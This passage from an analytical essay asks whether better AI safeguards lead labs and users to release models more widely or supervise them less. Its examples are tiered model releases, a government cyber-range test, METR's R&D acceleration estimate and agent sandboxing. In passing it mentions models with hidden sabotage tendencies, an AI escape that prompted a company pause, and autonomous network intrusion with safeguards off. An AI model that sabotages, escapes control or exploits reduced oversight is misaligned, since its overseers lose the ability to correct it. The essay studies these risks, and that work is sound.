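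Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but thinks AI development must slow down. To test what a safety policy contributes to such sacrifices, researchers would need examples of releases the company delayed, with the planned dates and the policy clauses it relied on. They would also need examples of releases it considered delaying but went ahead with, because a list of sacrifices alone would make any company look careful.

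### Mythos and Fable

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted who could use it. That month, the model became the first to break into a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On 9 November, Anthropic released two versions of the same later model, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

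The two versions make an unusually good comparison because they share the same underlying model. Anthropic gives the version with stronger safeguards to the public and makes people apply for the other, which suggests that safeguards affect how widely it releases a model. In this limited sense, better safeguards probably increased exposure, as Anthropic intended.

Whether risk also grew depends on what Anthropic would have done without those safeguards. If it would have offered the model only to approved organisations, releasing Fable added some danger of misuse. Suppose the public uses Fable 100 times as much as approved organisations use Mythos, and each use would be equally dangerous without safeguards. Fable's safeguards would have to stop 99% of the harm for Fable to cause no more harm than Mythos, and the two together would still cause twice as much as Mythos alone. If Anthropic would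 instead have released the unprotected model to everyone, perhaps to keep up with competitors, the same safeguards would have prevented 99% of the harm.

Judging the extra harm by the number of users may also overstate it, because people with dangerous aims who couldn't use Fable might use another company's model. Fable could also help people defend themselves, for example by finding flaws in their own software. A full comparison would have to count both effects.

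Fable's extra safeguards address people who misuse AI, not AI that works against its developers. The release is therefore better evidence about how companies respond to safeguards in general than about AI control. Wider use could also give a model with a hidden tendency to commit sabotage more opportunities to do damage, which these safeguards don't address. PrEP raises a similar concern about infections it doesn't prevent.

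Anthropic finished one safeguard project about five weeks before it released Fable 5.2. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the goal, which was to build an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target date.

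We would expect that order of events if better safeguards bring releases forward, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic releases new models often. Anthropic might have chosen the November date for commercial reasons and finished the testing system early by coincidence. Records of the planned release date from before and after 6 October would show whether the plan changed. To estimate the effect on risk, researchers would also need to know how much people use each version and how often Fable's safeguards fail against people determined to get around them.

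### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. About two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help.

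The network was well protected and had no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was only $168, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. However, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards.

The test therefore measured how dangerous the models would be without safeguards, which corresponds to *d*, the relative danger of the new system, in the break-even formula. It did not measure *e*, the share of the danger that safeguards remove. If GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards were ten times as dangerous per use as the model it replaced, its safeguards would have to remove 90% of the danger to keep the risk per use the same, and 95% to keep the total risk the same if use doubled. To check whether the safeguards achieve this, testers would have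 to attack the protected version that the public can use, and OpenAI would have to disclose how much use had grown.

The institute thinks the findings support the "Critical" rating, so they do not show that OpenAI misjudged the model. OpenAI knew that Astra could be very dangerous and released it with safeguards, much as Anthropic did with Fable. If OpenAI's safeguards had been weaker, it might have waited, offered the model only to selected customers, or released it anyway because Fable 5.2 had come out a few days earlier. Its pause in August makes waiting more plausible, but that pause followed an escape, which may have alarmed the company more than a high test score would. Any written plan for what to do if the safeguards failed their tests would be the best evidence of what OpenAI would have done.

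### Faster AI research at Anthropic

Safeguards that let companies use AI more freely in their own research might speed up progress even if release dates did not change. Anthropic allowed METR to examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

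METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation, based on an index that combines results from many tests, gave a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be different.

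Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still believe that progress had been steady apart from a jump when Mythos arrived. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A study of risk compensation that used only public releases could likewise miss growth inside the companies.

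METR's best guess was that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more computing power.

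Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If computing power stayed the same, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the rate of progress. If computing power doubled as well, labour would only have to double, and computing power would account for 45% of the speed-up. If computing power grew 2.5-fold, it would account for about 60%. These growth figures are illustrative, but they show that a company could do research twice as fast even if AI helped its staff much less than METR's estimate implies.

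METR does not attribute any of the acceleration to safeguards in its main conclusions. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's models became good enough to do more of the work. Safeguards could still have helped if managers would not have let AI work on important code without monitoring. OpenAI's August pause shows that a safeguard failure can interrupt internal use, but not how much of Anthropic's progress depended on better safeguards.

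The order of changes inside Anthropic could help separate the two explanations. Compensation would be a likely cause if teams gave AI more freedom soon after getting a better monitor while using the same model, whereas capability would be a better explanation if they did so when a better model arrived with no change in monitoring. Anthropic may soon have suitable data, because its policy includes a plan to log all critical AI development activities to detect security problems and worrying behaviour. Researchers could use the same logs to see how permissions changed.

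*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how much of their research AI does, whether this speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the work keeps pace. Such figures would help test whether control research speeds up both kinds of research equally. But outsiders may not get to see them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Even with full access, outsiders might not be able to isolate the effect of control research, since a company can improve its monitoring and its models in the same week.

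Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company considers the threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by automated research. In July 2026 it clarified that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that only a day earlier the company had published a safety document in which it said Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, because the safety document assessed a single model, while the investor statement was about where the company's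 research was heading.

Under the original policy, reaching a new level without adequate safeguards would have required a pause. Now, if the threshold is met, Anthropic should carry out ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside reviews. It has promised to delay only in the situations listed earlier, which depend on its competitors. Better safeguards are therefore less likely to speed up Anthropic's research by satisfying a formal rule, though its leaders could still decide to go faster because of them. Amodei has proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones. Such a limit would hold back companies whose own policies allow them to continue.

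### How closely users supervise AI agents

People who use AI agents also decide how much freedom to give them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can have it ask for permission before it acts or let it work without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

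Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This differs from the worry with partly automated cars, which is that drivers lose interest. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone steps in.

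This change may not be risk compensation, because experience is not a safeguard. People may trust the agent more after seeing it work well, or learn which tasks they can safely leave to it. People who have bad experiences may also stop using it, so the remaining users would be more trusting even if nobody changed their mind. Following the same people over time would rule out this last explanation, but the agent would also be improving as they gained experience.

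Sandboxing is a more direct example of added protection. A sandbox restricts which files and websites an agent can reach, so the agent can do more inside those limits without asking. Anthropic reported in *Making Claude Code more secure and autonomous* (2025) that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. People therefore check fewer actions, a deliberate exchange of some human review for the sandbox's restrictions.

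Suppose users who are asked to approve every action catch 30% of the harmful ones. If sandboxing removes 84% of these requests, and harmful actions are spread evenly among them, users will catch only 4.8% of harmful actions. The sandbox would then have to prevent about 26% of the remaining harm to make up for the lost checks. A good sandbox might prevent much more than that when an agent deletes the wrong files, but it would do little about a hidden flaw in code that the user later installs elsewhere.

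Companies could measure users' responses more easily than their own. A company could give a new sandbox to randomly chosen users and tell only half of them about it, with everyone starting on the same approval settings. If the users who knew about the sandbox switched off more approvals than those who did not, the difference would show how much people compensate for protection they know they have. The company could also count harmful actions in both groups, and among users without the sandbox, to see how much of the sandbox's benefit remained.
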